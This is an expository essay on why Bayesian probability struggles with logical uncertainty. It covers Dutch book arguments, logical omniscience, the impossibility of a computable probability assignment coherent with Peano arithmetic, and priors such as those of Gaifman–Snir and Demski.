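# Gödelian and realizability obstacles to a Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty

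## What would it mean to treat mathematical questions as a Bayesian?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. The definition of π and the rules of arithmetic determine, in principle, whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7, but nobody has the computing power to calculate it. Most people would put the probability at about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, pointed out that this is odd, since the digit is fixed and not random. Number theorists make finer guesses of the same kind. Before testing any divisors, a reasonable probability that some huge number N is prime is 1/ln N. People make such judgments about unproved conjectures too. After Yitang Zhang's 2014 proof of a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, felt tempted to raise their confidence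 in the twin prime conjecture, and asked how much the proof should raise it.

Bayesian probability theory is the standard account of how to hold and revise degrees of belief, so it is the natural place to start. It works well for coins, cards and medical tests, but it quickly runs into trouble with mathematics because its rules don't allow doubt about anything that one's beliefs already imply.

### Worlds, weights and bets

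A sealed computer is about to display either a 0 or a 1, and an observer does not know which program it is running. A Bayesian observer lists the ways the world might be (here, the programs that might be running) and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The probability of a statement A, written P(A), is the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. Therefore, no probability is negative, a statement true in every world has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their probabilities.

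When the observer learns that E is true, the observer discards the worlds in which E is false and scales up the remaining weights until they total 1 again. This is called conditioning, and its formula is P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E). Suppose the observer gives weight 1/2 to a program that always shows 1, and weight 1/2 to a program that tosses an internal fair coin and shows the result as 0 or 1. If the screen shows a 1, the constant program's weight stays at 1/2, and the coin program's weight falls to 1/4 because half of it was on a toss of 0. Rescaling then gives the two programs weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

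The usual argument that beliefs should obey these rules is about betting. Suppose the observer treats P(A) as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. An observer who gives 0.6 to "the screen will show 1" and 0.5 to "the screen will show 0" will pay $1.10 for the two tickets together. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so the observer loses ten cents whatever the screen shows. Philosophers call a set of bets with a sure loss a Dutch book, and the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each rule, how a bookie can assemble a Dutch book against an observer whose prices break it. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, that no Dutch book can be made against prices that obey the rules (with some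 care over which bets count).

David Lewis extended the argument to learning, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) recounts: an agent ought to plan to update by conditioning. An example from Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, uses three wagers to illustrate this. The agent pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if E is true. The agent also sells a $1 ticket on some statement S for 50 cents, with the sale cancelled if E is false. Suppose E turns out true. Conditioning would keep the price of S at 50 cents, but this agent now values the ticket at 60 cents and buys one at that price. The two tickets on S cancel out, leaving a 10-cent loss from the trades and an 8-cent profit on the first wager, for a net loss of 2 cents. The agent also loses 2 cents if E is false, because the first ticket is worthless and no other wager takes effect.

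### Why certainty spreads to every theorem

If A implies B, every world where A is true is also a world where B is true, so the B-worlds have at least as much total weight as the A-worlds. In symbols, P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B) = P(A) + P(not-A and B) ≥ P(A).

A theorem is a consequence of axioms, so an observer who gives the axioms probability 1 must also give every theorem probability 1, even before anyone has found a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian is as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, a perfect Bayesian gives it probability 0. The assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience.

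Suppose a label on the sealed computer now gives its whole program, which computes the 87,653rd digit of π and shows 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. The observer still cannot say what the screen will show. Before the label was added, this uncertainty was empirical. It concerned a fact about the world that logic and the observer's present beliefs do not settle, and only looking inside the box or at the screen could have removed it. Now the uncertainty is logical, because thinking for long enough would remove it without any new observation. Most practical cases mix the two. For instance, the observer may know the program but not its input, and could not easily work out the output even if they knew the input.

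The betting argument makes the demand stricter. Suppose the observer will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Somebody who has calculated the digit can profit either way, by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 and selling it if it is not. The same is true at any price strictly between 0 and a dollar. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the general point that a bookie can run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind by knowing just one logical fact that the other party does not.

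The rules require more or less omniscience depending on how they are stated. The weakest version requires probability 1 only for tautologies, the sentences that are true on every row of a truth table. An assignment that meets this version is called propositionally coherent, but it may still miss consequences that depend on "all" and "some", or on the axioms of arithmetic. People fall short of even this standard. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", is a tautology. It is, but the student is surely not irrational to have doubts at the start, or to grow more confident as each of the four rows comes out true. Still, a program could achieve propositional coherence, because truth tables are finite and a machine can fill them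 in, whereas there is no such table for the consequences of a set of axioms.

One can accept the arithmetic of the Dutch book and still deny that it shows anyone to be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who must post odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Posting 0 or 1 at random might be exactly right, whereas 0.5 is certain to be exploitable, yet 0.5 seems the more sensible belief for a person with no idea. Whether the agent is irrational depends largely on what "sure" means. If a sure loss is one that somebody in the agent's position could foresee, then betting 10 cents on an unknown digit involves no sure loss.

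Pettigrew puts the dispute in terms of possible worlds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every possible world, and the Dutch book argument for logical omniscience works only if "possible" means logically possible. On Pettigrew's view, which builds on a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, the relevant worlds are those a person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, and these may include contradictory ones. This seems to be the right explanation of why the argument proves too much, but it leaves open how much probability to give each unexamined impossible world.

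### Why ordinary evidence needs the same repair

Bayesian reasoning about empirical questions cannot be cleanly separated from mathematics, with the mathematics left to mathematicians as a special case. A hypothesis about the world gains support by predicting what happens, but only through predictions that someone is able to derive from it.

The observer of the sealed computer without the label now gives weight 1/2 to the constant program that always shows 1, and 1/2 to a "π program" that shows 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is odd and 0 if it is even. The screen shows a 1. To condition on this, the observer needs the probability of a 1 under each hypothesis. It is 1 under the constant program, and either 1 or 0 under the π program, depending on a digit that nobody can calculate. If the digit is odd, the weights should stay at 1/2 because both programs predicted the 1 equally well, whereas an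 even digit would mean that the 1 refutes the π program. A logically omniscient observer would know which update to make. A real observer does not, and the sensible stopgap of treating the digit like a coin toss, which gives the π program 1/3 as in the earlier example, uses a probability of 1/2 that the laws of probability forbid.

Suppose the observer goes ahead anyway. There are then four worlds, one for each pairing of a program with an odd or even digit, and each gets probability 1/4. (Two of the four are logically impossible, but the observer cannot tell which two.) The 1 on the screen rules out only the world with the π program and an even digit, so the other three rise to 1/3 each. The probability of the π program falls to 1/3, and the probability that the digit is odd rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the output on the screen is evidence about a digit of π. A mathematical proof can also be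 evidence about which program is in the box. If somebody later proves that the digit is odd, the probability of the π program returns to 1/2. A theory that covered only one kind of uncertainty could not describe either update.

Scientific theories are often in the position of the π program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent who knows the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions, but can work out what they imply only very roughly. The agent has the right theory in the ordinary sense, but it hardly knows anything in the Bayesian sense, because hypothesis testing requires each hypothesis to give a definite probability for each observation, and the agent cannot derive these probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a pair of scales, on which observations remove weights, and logic to a tree that grows forever from its axioms.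 A reasoner who has not seen the relevant branch doesn't know which side of the scales to put the weight on. The four-world calculation puts weight on both sides until a proof removes it from one. That works for a single digit, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that, over an endless supply of such questions, beliefs managed in this way can swing back and forth forever.

### Arithmetic as the test case

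Describing the problem exactly requires a definite set of mathematical statements, and the usual choice is those of Peano arithmetic (PA). PA is the standard set of first-order axioms for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), where "first-order" means that "for all" and "there is" range over numbers, not sets of numbers. A handful of the axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, it holds of every number.

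A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check any proposed proof. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof, refutable if its negation has one, and undecidable if neither does. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, PA has undecidable sentences if it is consistent. PA can also express facts about programs. If a program eventually stops, PA proves a sentence stating what it outputs. So a question about the labelled computer is a question about which of two sentences is a theorem.

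Finite checking reveals more about some sentences than others. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the form "for all n, a checkable fact holds", where a program can settle each case. Logicians call such sentences Π1. PA can refute any false Π1 sentence by verifying a counterexample, but it may be unable to prove a true one. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a larger number m such that m and m + 2 are both prime. This is a Π2 sentence, with the form "for all n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds". Finite checking reveals less here, because finding another pair of twin primes doesn't establish the claim for all n, and a long search that finds no pair doesn't rule out one further out.

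An assignment of probabilities to sentences is computable if some program, given a sentence and a requested accuracy, always stops and returns the probability to within that accuracy. It is limit-computable if some program, given a sentence, produces an endless series of guesses that converge on the probability, even if nothing indicates when they are close. For example, a program can guess whether a sentence is a theorem by searching through all possible proofs, answering "no" until it finds one and "yes" from then on. Its guesses are eventually right and stay right, but a "no" after a million years may mean either that there is no proof or that the search has not reached it.

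An assignment of probabilities is coherent with PA if it gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and gives "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B whenever PA proves them incompatible. This is the Bayesian ideal applied to arithmetic, and it can be described in terms of possible worlds. Yuan cites a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, that every such assignment amounts to a weighting of the models of PA, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. For present purposes, each world can be treated as a completion of PA, a consistent extension that decides every sentence as true or false. Completions disagree about undecidable sentences, so a coherent reasoner can be unsure of those. But they all agree about theorems, including those that give the digits of π, so a coherent reasoner is certain of every digit, however remote, and cannot change its mind just by thinking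 for longer. Yuan notes that such a reasoner can still learn something, for example by coming to accept that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove if it is consistent.

### From a missing theory to two obstacles

Good (1950) raised this complaint before the field that now studies it existed. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, he observed that for betting purposes it is natural to give a probability of about 1/10 to the statement that the millionth figure of π is a 7, but conceded that his theory, like most others, "forces us to reject this judgment". He suggested a small amendment to the axiom that makes equivalent statements interchangeable in any probability, so that it would apply only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction would then become unreasonable only when somebody derives the contradiction. Good thought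 the matter was also of practical importance, because chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume results that look likely, as when someone takes a sequence to be near its limit because the last three terms are close together.

Good's amendment permits the 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer it to 9/10. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same criticism of later proposals that relax the laws until a proof is found, because these leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. It is also unclear what would count as success, so researchers have tended to list properties a good method should have. It should be computable. If a program can output only one number, the probabilities that it outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 should sum to at most 1, even while nobody can run it. Each possible value of a remote digit of π should get a probability of about 1/10. No sentence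 should get probability 0 or 1 without a proof, and there should be some workable notion of conditioning. In 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, surveyed the subject. Their abstract, which appeared in MIRI's *New report* (2015), stated that no satisfactory theory yet existed.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that finding a better prior would not close this gap, and their argument combines two obstacles that look unrelated at first. The first, from the family of results around Gödel's theorem, is that no computable assignment of probabilities is coherent with PA. The second, from learning theory, is that Bayesian updating is guaranteed to converge to the truth only under realizability, the assumption that the prior gives positive probability to the process generating the data. A computable prior over mathematics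 cannot meet this assumption.

The two obstacles are linked because the first also applies to the hypotheses inside a reasoner's prior. No program can compute a coherent assignment, so a reasoner with finite powers would seemingly take a computable one that is inconsistent with some theorems, condition on theorems as it proves them, and expect the inconsistencies to disappear. But if none of its hypotheses is consistent with everything that arithmetic proves, it has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and Demski and Garrabrant say that its beliefs then oscillate wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates, as one would hope.

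## Why can no computable probability assignment agree with everything arithmetic proves?

An assignment coherent with PA has no choice about the sentences that PA decides, but it can spread its confidence over the undecidable ones in endlessly many ways. With so much freedom, one might hope that at least one coherent assignment is simple enough for a program to compute. None is, and there are two short proofs of this. Both assume that PA proves no falsehoods, as nearly all mathematicians believe, and is therefore consistent. (An inconsistent theory proves every sentence along with its negation, so no assignment could be coherent with it.)

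### Probability as weight on a tree

A program can list all the sentences of arithmetic in order of length, as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. A completion of PA includes each sentence or its negation, so it corresponds to an infinite path through a tree in which the nth fork on every path has one branch for Aₙ and one for not-Aₙ. A coherent assignment P gives each point in the tree a weight, which is the probability that all the sentences on the path to it are true. The starting point has weight 1. If C is the conjunction of the sentences on the path to a fork and A is the next sentence in the list, then P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not-A), so the weight at the fork equals the total weight of its two branches. A branch has weight 0 once the sentences on its path contradict PA, because PA refutes their conjunction.

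Suppose the first sentence on the list is "PA is consistent", which PA can neither prove nor refute, and the second is "1 + 1 = 2". An assignment might send 0.9 of the weight down the "true" branch at the first fork and 0.1 down the other. All the weight must go down the "true" branch at the second fork, on both sides of the tree.

This makes precise the earlier description of a coherent assignment as a weighting of completions. The weighting is a probability measure, and every probability measure on the completions gives a coherent assignment, in which P(A) is the total weight of the completions that contain A. (Every single completion can have weight 0, just as a dart can be sure to hit the board while having probability 0 of hitting any exact point.) The correspondence goes back to *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964), and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier,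 Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves it for PA. The only delicate point is whether an endless series of ever stricter conditions could each keep some fixed positive amount of weight although no completion meets all of them. This cannot happen, because proofs are finite. If no completion meets all the conditions, PA can derive a contradiction from finitely many of them, so the weight is 0 once those are imposed.

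### Sorting theorems from refutable sentences

Suppose some program computes a coherent P. One can then write a second program, a sorter, which takes any sentence A, obtains P(A) to within 1/4, and outputs "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. A theorem has probability 1, so the approximate value is at least 3/4 and the sorter outputs "yes". A refutable sentence has probability 0, so the approximate value is at most 1/4 and the sorter outputs "no". An undecidable sentence may get either output, but the sorter always stops. (It has to work from the approximation, because if a probability is exactly 1/2, no finite accuracy will show that it is not slightly more.)

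No such sorter can exist. Logicians therefore call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable. The proof runs the sorter on a sentence about a program that itself uses the sorter. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program e as input, writes out the arithmetical sentence "program e, given its own text as input, outputs 1", and runs the sorter on that sentence. D then outputs 0 if the sorter outputs "yes", and 1 if it outputs "no".

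When D runs on its own text, it writes the sentence G, "D, given its own text as input, outputs 1". If the sorter answers "yes" to G, D outputs 0. PA proves what any program that halts will output, so PA refutes G, and the sorter should have answered "no". If the sorter answers "no", D outputs 1, so PA proves G, and the sorter should have answered "yes".

The proof never adds two probabilities, so the obstacle does not depend on the additive law. The probabilities also don't have to be exactly 1 and 0. An assignment that gave every theorem at least 0.51 and every refutable sentence at most 0.49 would also yield a sorter, with a finer approximation, so no program can compute such an assignment either.

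A computable assignment can give every theorem a higher probability than its negation only if the difference is allowed to become arbitrarily small. For example, a program can start every sentence at 1/2, then raise the value by 1/2ⁿ if the nth proof it checks is the first to prove the sentence, or lower it by 1/2ⁿ if that proof is the first to refute it. This assignment is computable because only finitely many proofs need to be checked to reach any given accuracy. It gives every theorem a higher probability than its negation, but if the proof comes late in the search, the difference is too small to be useful.

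For any computable assignment, the argument also gives a specific sentence that the assignment gets wrong. This sentence is G, which is built from the assignment using the sorter and D, and amounts to the claim that the assignment gives G a low probability. If D outputs 0, G is refutable but has a probability above 1/4. If D outputs 1, G is a theorem but has a probability of at most 3/4. Either way, the assignment is wrong about G by at least 1/4, and finding out which case holds takes little longer than running the assignment once on G. So the errors are not confined to theorems whose proofs are too long to find.

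### Following the weight

The second proof, which Mercier and colleagues use, goes down the tree and gives a better idea of how hard the task is. Suppose again that a program computes P. A second program starts at the top of the tree, where the weight is 1. At each fork, the weights of the branches add up to the positive weight at the fork, so at least one branch must have positive weight. The program approximates both weights more and more accurately until one is definitely above 0, then follows that branch and repeats the process at the next fork, forever.

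Every point on the resulting path has positive weight. Each finite stretch of the path is therefore consistent with PA, because an inconsistent stretch would have weight 0. Since proofs are finite, the whole path is consistent with PA too. The path also assigns true or false to every sentence, so it is a computable completion of PA.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form due to J. Barkley Rosser, rules this out. If a consistent theory contains PA and a program can list its axioms, then it leaves some sentence undecided. A program that computed a completion could simply list all the sentences in it as axioms, and these would leave nothing undecided. (Mercier and colleagues describe the path as the leftmost one with positive weight, but the program really has to accept whichever branch it first finds to be positive. Always preferring the left would mean confirming that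 a left-hand branch has weight exactly 0, which no approximation can do.)

The same procedure works for a coherent assignment that is not computable, so a program that can look up the values of any coherent assignment can construct a completion. Conversely, every completion is a coherent assignment whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Finding coherent probabilities therefore takes at least as much computing power as settling every question of arithmetic in some consistent way, even if probabilities between 0 and 1 are allowed.

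A device that could always tell whether a given program will ever stop could compute a completion, but less power is enough. *The complexity of completions in partial combinatory algebra* (2023) draws on two known results about this. Anything that can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences can also compute a completion, and some completions are "low", which implies that they hold strictly less information than the halting device.

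Randomised algorithms cannot get around this obstacle. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) calls an infinite sequence "deep" if no randomised algorithm has a non-trivial chance of producing it, and completions of PA are a standard example. Suppose a randomised program produced a completion, not necessarily the same one each time, with probability above 3/4. Given a sentence, an ordinary program could work through the possible coin tosses until either "true" or "false" had a total probability above 1/4. One of them must reach that threshold, because together they exceed 3/4. It would be "true" for a theorem and "false" for a refutable sentence, since the randomised program goes wrong less than 1/4 of the time. The ordinary program would then be a sorter, which is impossible. With some refinement, the argument covers any probability above 0.

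### Why undecidable sentences are not to blame

The difficulty comes from the sentences that PA decides, because no program can tell which sentences those are. The undecidable sentences that popular accounts of Gödel's theorem concentrate on don't cause this problem, since a coherent assignment can give them intermediate probabilities.

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication, does have a computable coherent assignment. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory is complete and that a program can decide every sentence in its language, so the program can assign 1 to each truth and 0 to each falsehood. The theory still has infinitely many numbers and infinitely many sentences, so infinity can't be the obstacle. The difference is that Presburger arithmetic can't express the sentence G. With both addition and multiplication, arithmetic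 can encode the whole run of a program as one number and so express "program e outputs 1", which it can't do with addition alone.

A computable procedure can still be impractical. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, in the worst case, any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic needs a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence. A real reasoner would also be uncertain about many sentences of Presburger arithmetic, but only for lack of time.

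A computable coherent assignment can exist even when no program can tell which sentences are decided. Pure first-order logic, with no axioms about numbers, is an example. No program can tell in general whether a sentence is valid, meaning true in every structure. Yet a simple coherent assignment gives each sentence probability 1 if it is true in a structure with just one object, and 0 if it is false there. A program can compute this because there is only one object to check, and every valid sentence gets probability 1 because it is true in every structure.

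*Probabilities on Finite Models* (Fagin, 1976) gives a less trivial example, for languages that have predicates but no names or function symbols. Fagin showed that, for any sentence in such a language, the fraction of structures with n objects in which the sentence is true tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. The sentences with limit 1 are exactly the theorems of one complete theory, which Gaifman had introduced earlier. A program can list the axioms of that theory, so it can find the limit for any sentence by searching for a proof of the sentence or its negation.

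These assignments give probability 1 to many sentences that are not valid, so we cannot use them to tell which sentences are valid. For the same reason, Mercier and colleagues go slightly too far when they remark that a function with probability 1 for all theorems must have some means of determining theoremhood. Arithmetic differs because of inseparability. Any program that always stops and outputs "yes" for every theorem of PA also outputs "yes" for something PA refutes, whatever it outputs for undecidable sentences. Stronger axioms would not help, because the argument with D works for any consistent theory that proves what halting programs output, such as the usual axioms of set theory.

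### Adding empirical facts to arithmetic

*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) develops a framework for hypotheses that combine numbers with facts about the world, as most scientific hypotheses do. It starts with the language of arithmetic and adds empirical symbols, such as H(n) for "toss n lands heads". Different worlds have different sequences of heads and tails, but all worlds share the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... and the same arithmetical truths. A single prior then assigns probabilities to both the data and the hypotheses, including "the proportion of heads tends to 1/2" and "some program computes the sequence of tosses".

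Their priors obey a rule that others later named the Gaifman condition. As n grows, the probability of "F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)" must tend to the probability of "there is an n such that F(n)". With a fair coin, the probability of at least one head in the first n tosses is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 1, so the probability that some toss lands heads is 1. A matching rule holds for "for all n", with "and" in place of "or". Without the condition, a reasoner could be certain for every n that the first n tosses all land heads, and still doubt that every toss does.

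Under this condition, a prior's values for simple facts such as H(3), and for their combinations with "and", "or" and "not", determine its value for every other sentence in the language. Gaifman and Snir also proved that, as a reasoner learns more and more of the simple facts, the probability of any hypothesis in the language tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the prior gave probability 0.

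All worlds agree about arithmetic, so every true arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, including sentences PA cannot decide. Gaifman and Snir pointed out that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. An assignment P is arithmetically definable if some formula expresses "q is within 1/n of P(A)", with numbers as codes for sentences. Definability is a much weaker condition than computability. All computable and limit-computable functions are definable, as are limits of limit-computable functions, and so on for any finite number of steps.

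If P were definable, the formula "P(A) is above 1/2" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem (1933) rules out such a formula, because one could use it to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

Gaifman and Snir's solution was to classify a prior only by its values on the simple facts and their combinations. A coin with a computable bias then counts as a computable prior. But no prior in the framework is computable on all sentences of the form "there is an n such that a checkable fact holds". These include every sentence of the form "program e eventually stops", so computing their probabilities would solve the halting problem. Each further alternation between "for all" and "there is" requires at least one more limit.

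They also found that keeping an open mind requires more complex priors. They call a prior dogmatic about a hypothesis if it gives the hypothesis probability 0 even though it could be true, since no evidence can raise a probability of 0. For every computable prior, there is a hypothesis of the form "heads come up exactly where this program puts them" that gets probability 0, although another computable prior gives it probability 1. This construction develops an idea of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A limit-computable prior can avoid ruling out anything that any computable prior allows. But it is dogmatic about hypotheses at its own level of complexity, and the same is true at every higher level.

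Every definable prior gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that a sequence of coin flips lands heads exactly at the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. If a definable prior gave this hypothesis positive probability, then a sentence A would be true exactly when the prior gave positive probability to "the hypothesis holds, and the flip at A's code number lands heads". This would define arithmetical truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

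### Replacing truth with provability

Later work has extended this approach to richer languages, such as the higher-order logic of *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), which can quantify over sets and functions as well as objects. Mercier and colleagues instead look for the assumptions that make the probabilities so complex. They take two requirements from Putnam: an inductive logic should have a language rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. In their view, Gaifman and Snir's classification meets the second requirement only by abandoning the first, because the simple facts and their combinations contain no arithmetic except the names of numbers.

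The paper's first theorem is the undefinability result, with a full proof. The paper then shows that the Gaifman condition follows from this framework. If every world contains only the ordinary numbers, then "some n has property F" is true in a world exactly when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2), and so on is true there. Its probability is therefore the limit, as k grows, of the probability that at least one of F(0), ..., F(k) is true, as the condition requires.

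Mercier and colleagues prove that even if we allow worlds with other domains and require only coherence with PA, adding the Gaifman condition as an extra rule still forces P to give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Goldbach's conjecture is a simple example. If it is true, PA proves it separately for each even number from 4 onward, so "it holds up to n" has probability 1 for every n, and the Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture itself probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes it, so it gets probability 0. The twin prime conjecture requires a second use of the condition. By the same kind of reasoning, "there is a pair of twin primes above n" has probability 1 or 0 for each n, depending on whether it is true, and applying the condition again gives the conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The proof extends this reasoning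 to sentences with any number of quantifiers. A reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition therefore can't be unsure of any arithmetical sentence, and by Tarski's theorem the assignment is again undefinable.

The only option left is to drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence with PA, which is a real loss. Let F(n) be "n is the code of a proof in PA that 0 = 1". PA refutes F(n) for each particular n, so for every n, the probability that any of the first n numbers codes such a proof is 0. But the assignment in the tree example gives "PA is consistent" a probability of only 0.9, so it gives "there is an n such that F(n)" a probability of 0.1. This 0.1 is on completions that are true only in structures with extra, non-standard "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and the code of the supposed proof is one of these extra numbers. Checking more ordinary numbers cannot remove the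 doubt, because the reasoner was already certain about each of them.

Mercier and colleagues prove that some limit-computable assignments are coherent with PA, so a coherent assignment can be definable even though it can't be computable. The simplest example is a single completion of PA, which a program reaches by guessing and revising. A weighted mixture of several completions gives some sentences probabilities between 0 and 1, which conditioning can change. Their final theorem uses the branch-following argument to show that no simpler kind of assignment is coherent with PA.

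That theorem also rules out a program that approximates P from below, with lower bounds that converge to the probability of every sentence. Subtracting a lower bound on the probability of not-A from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of A. Such a program would therefore make P computable, which is impossible.

### Is this just logical omniscience again?

Mercier and colleagues call their requirement an instance of the problem of logical omniscience, and one could object that these theorems only restate that problem in technical language. But they think the results sharpen the problem by showing that an omniscient reasoner is uncomputable as well as unrealistic.

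The objection is partly right. The sorting proof needs only high values for theorems and low values for refutable sentences, so it applies equally to someone who simply believes or disbelieves each sentence. It is really a theorem about omniscience, but omniscience alone does not make an assignment uncomputable. Propositional coherence requires omniscience about truth tables, and coherence with Presburger arithmetic requires omniscience about addition, yet programs can achieve both with enough time. Complaints about omniscience are usually about limited time and memory, and a reasoner could always be given more of those, but no amount would be enough for coherence with PA.

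How much this matters depends on whether "ought" implies "can". Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that it does, in the sense that a norm no computable agent could follow is not a norm for any real agent. Speed and memory vary between agents, so a theory of rationality based on them would set different standards for different agents. But computability limits every agent, assuming that no human or machine can compute anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, cannot.

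Lopez-Wild contrasts this view with Jennifer Carr's defence of ideal epistemology, which studies what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would believe, and in which "ought" does not imply "can". Someone who agrees with Carr can accept all the theorems above and keep coherence with PA as the ideal. This position is consistent, but Lopez-Wild complains that it counts a careful planner and someone who plans by tea leaves as equally irrational. Since every computable reasoner falls short of coherence with PA, a useful theory must be able to compare their failures.

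Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A, and that A implies B, be certain of B. The reasoner need not know any theorem in advance. A computable assignment can meet this requirement because the inference needs only truth-table logic, and the reasoner can then condition on theorems as it proves them. However, the sentence G limits what this conditioning can correct. Suppose the reasoner runs D, finds out whether G is true, and conditions on the answer. If the answer had positive probability, the result is another computable assignment with its own D and G, and it is wrong about the new G by at least 1/4.

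## What can a coherent prior do if it can only be approximated?

A prior that is coherent with PA cannot be computable, and the mildest way to give up computability is to make the prior limit-computable. Such a prior must spread its weight over more than one completion of PA to learn from evidence.

### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a prior by drawing sentences at random. A random grammar generates each sentence one symbol at a time, so every sentence has some chance of being drawn, and shorter ones are more likely. The procedure starts with a set of axioms, here those of PA, and draws sentences forever, keeping each one that is consistent with everything kept so far and discarding the rest. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure ever keeps it.

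Suppose the first draw is "1 + 1 = 3". PA refutes this, so the procedure discards it. The procedure keeps the second draw, "PA is consistent", and from then on discards "PA is inconsistent" and anything that implies it. In another run, "PA is inconsistent" might come up first. PA cannot refute that sentence, so the procedure would keep it even though it is false. Both sentences therefore have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

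The prior is coherent because each run eventually decides every sentence. The sentences kept so far are always consistent with A or with not-A, so the procedure eventually draws one of the two when it can keep it. It also eventually keeps every theorem of PA, since a theorem never contradicts the kept sentences. With probability 1, the kept sentences therefore form a completion of PA, which makes the prior a probability distribution over completions.

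No program can carry out the consistency check, since a contradiction might take arbitrarily long to appear. Demski approximates it in rounds. In round t, the program draws sentences until it gets A or not-A, spends t steps after each draw looking for a contradiction, and takes back the latest sentence if it finds one. Its estimate of the probability of A is the fraction of rounds that ended with A. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so the chance of missing one tends to 0 as t grows, and the estimates converge to the true prior. (Sam Eisenstat later used the same lottery with only a truth-table check, which a program can complete, and gave the drawn sentences a new interpretation, as *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes.)

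### Generalisations that stay in doubt

Demski concedes that the probability of a generalisation does not go to 1 as confirming instances accumulate. To see why, suppose we add a symbol H to the language, with H(n) for "toss n lands heads", and let K be the sentence "PA is inconsistent, and H(n) holds exactly when n does not code a proof in PA that 0 = 1". K is consistent with PA, so it has positive probability. PA proves of each particular number that it codes no such proof, so K implies H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on. But K also implies that H(n) is false for some n. A reasoner who sees only heads therefore never gets evidence against K and never becomes sure that every toss lands heads.

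*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, by Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, proposes that a better prior should be able to confirm every universal generalisation that could be true in a world where, roughly, every false generalisation has a counterexample the language can name. The paper proves that a prior can do this if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence true in at least one such world. The paper names the second condition after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

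The proof is a short calculation. "Every toss lands heads" implies that the first n tosses do, so its probability after n heads is P(all heads) / P(first n heads). Suppose the prior gives "all heads" a probability of 0.01. Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 0.01 as n grows, so the ratio rises towards 1. Without the condition, sentences like K might make the denominator level off at 0.015, and the reasoner's confidence would level off at 2/3.

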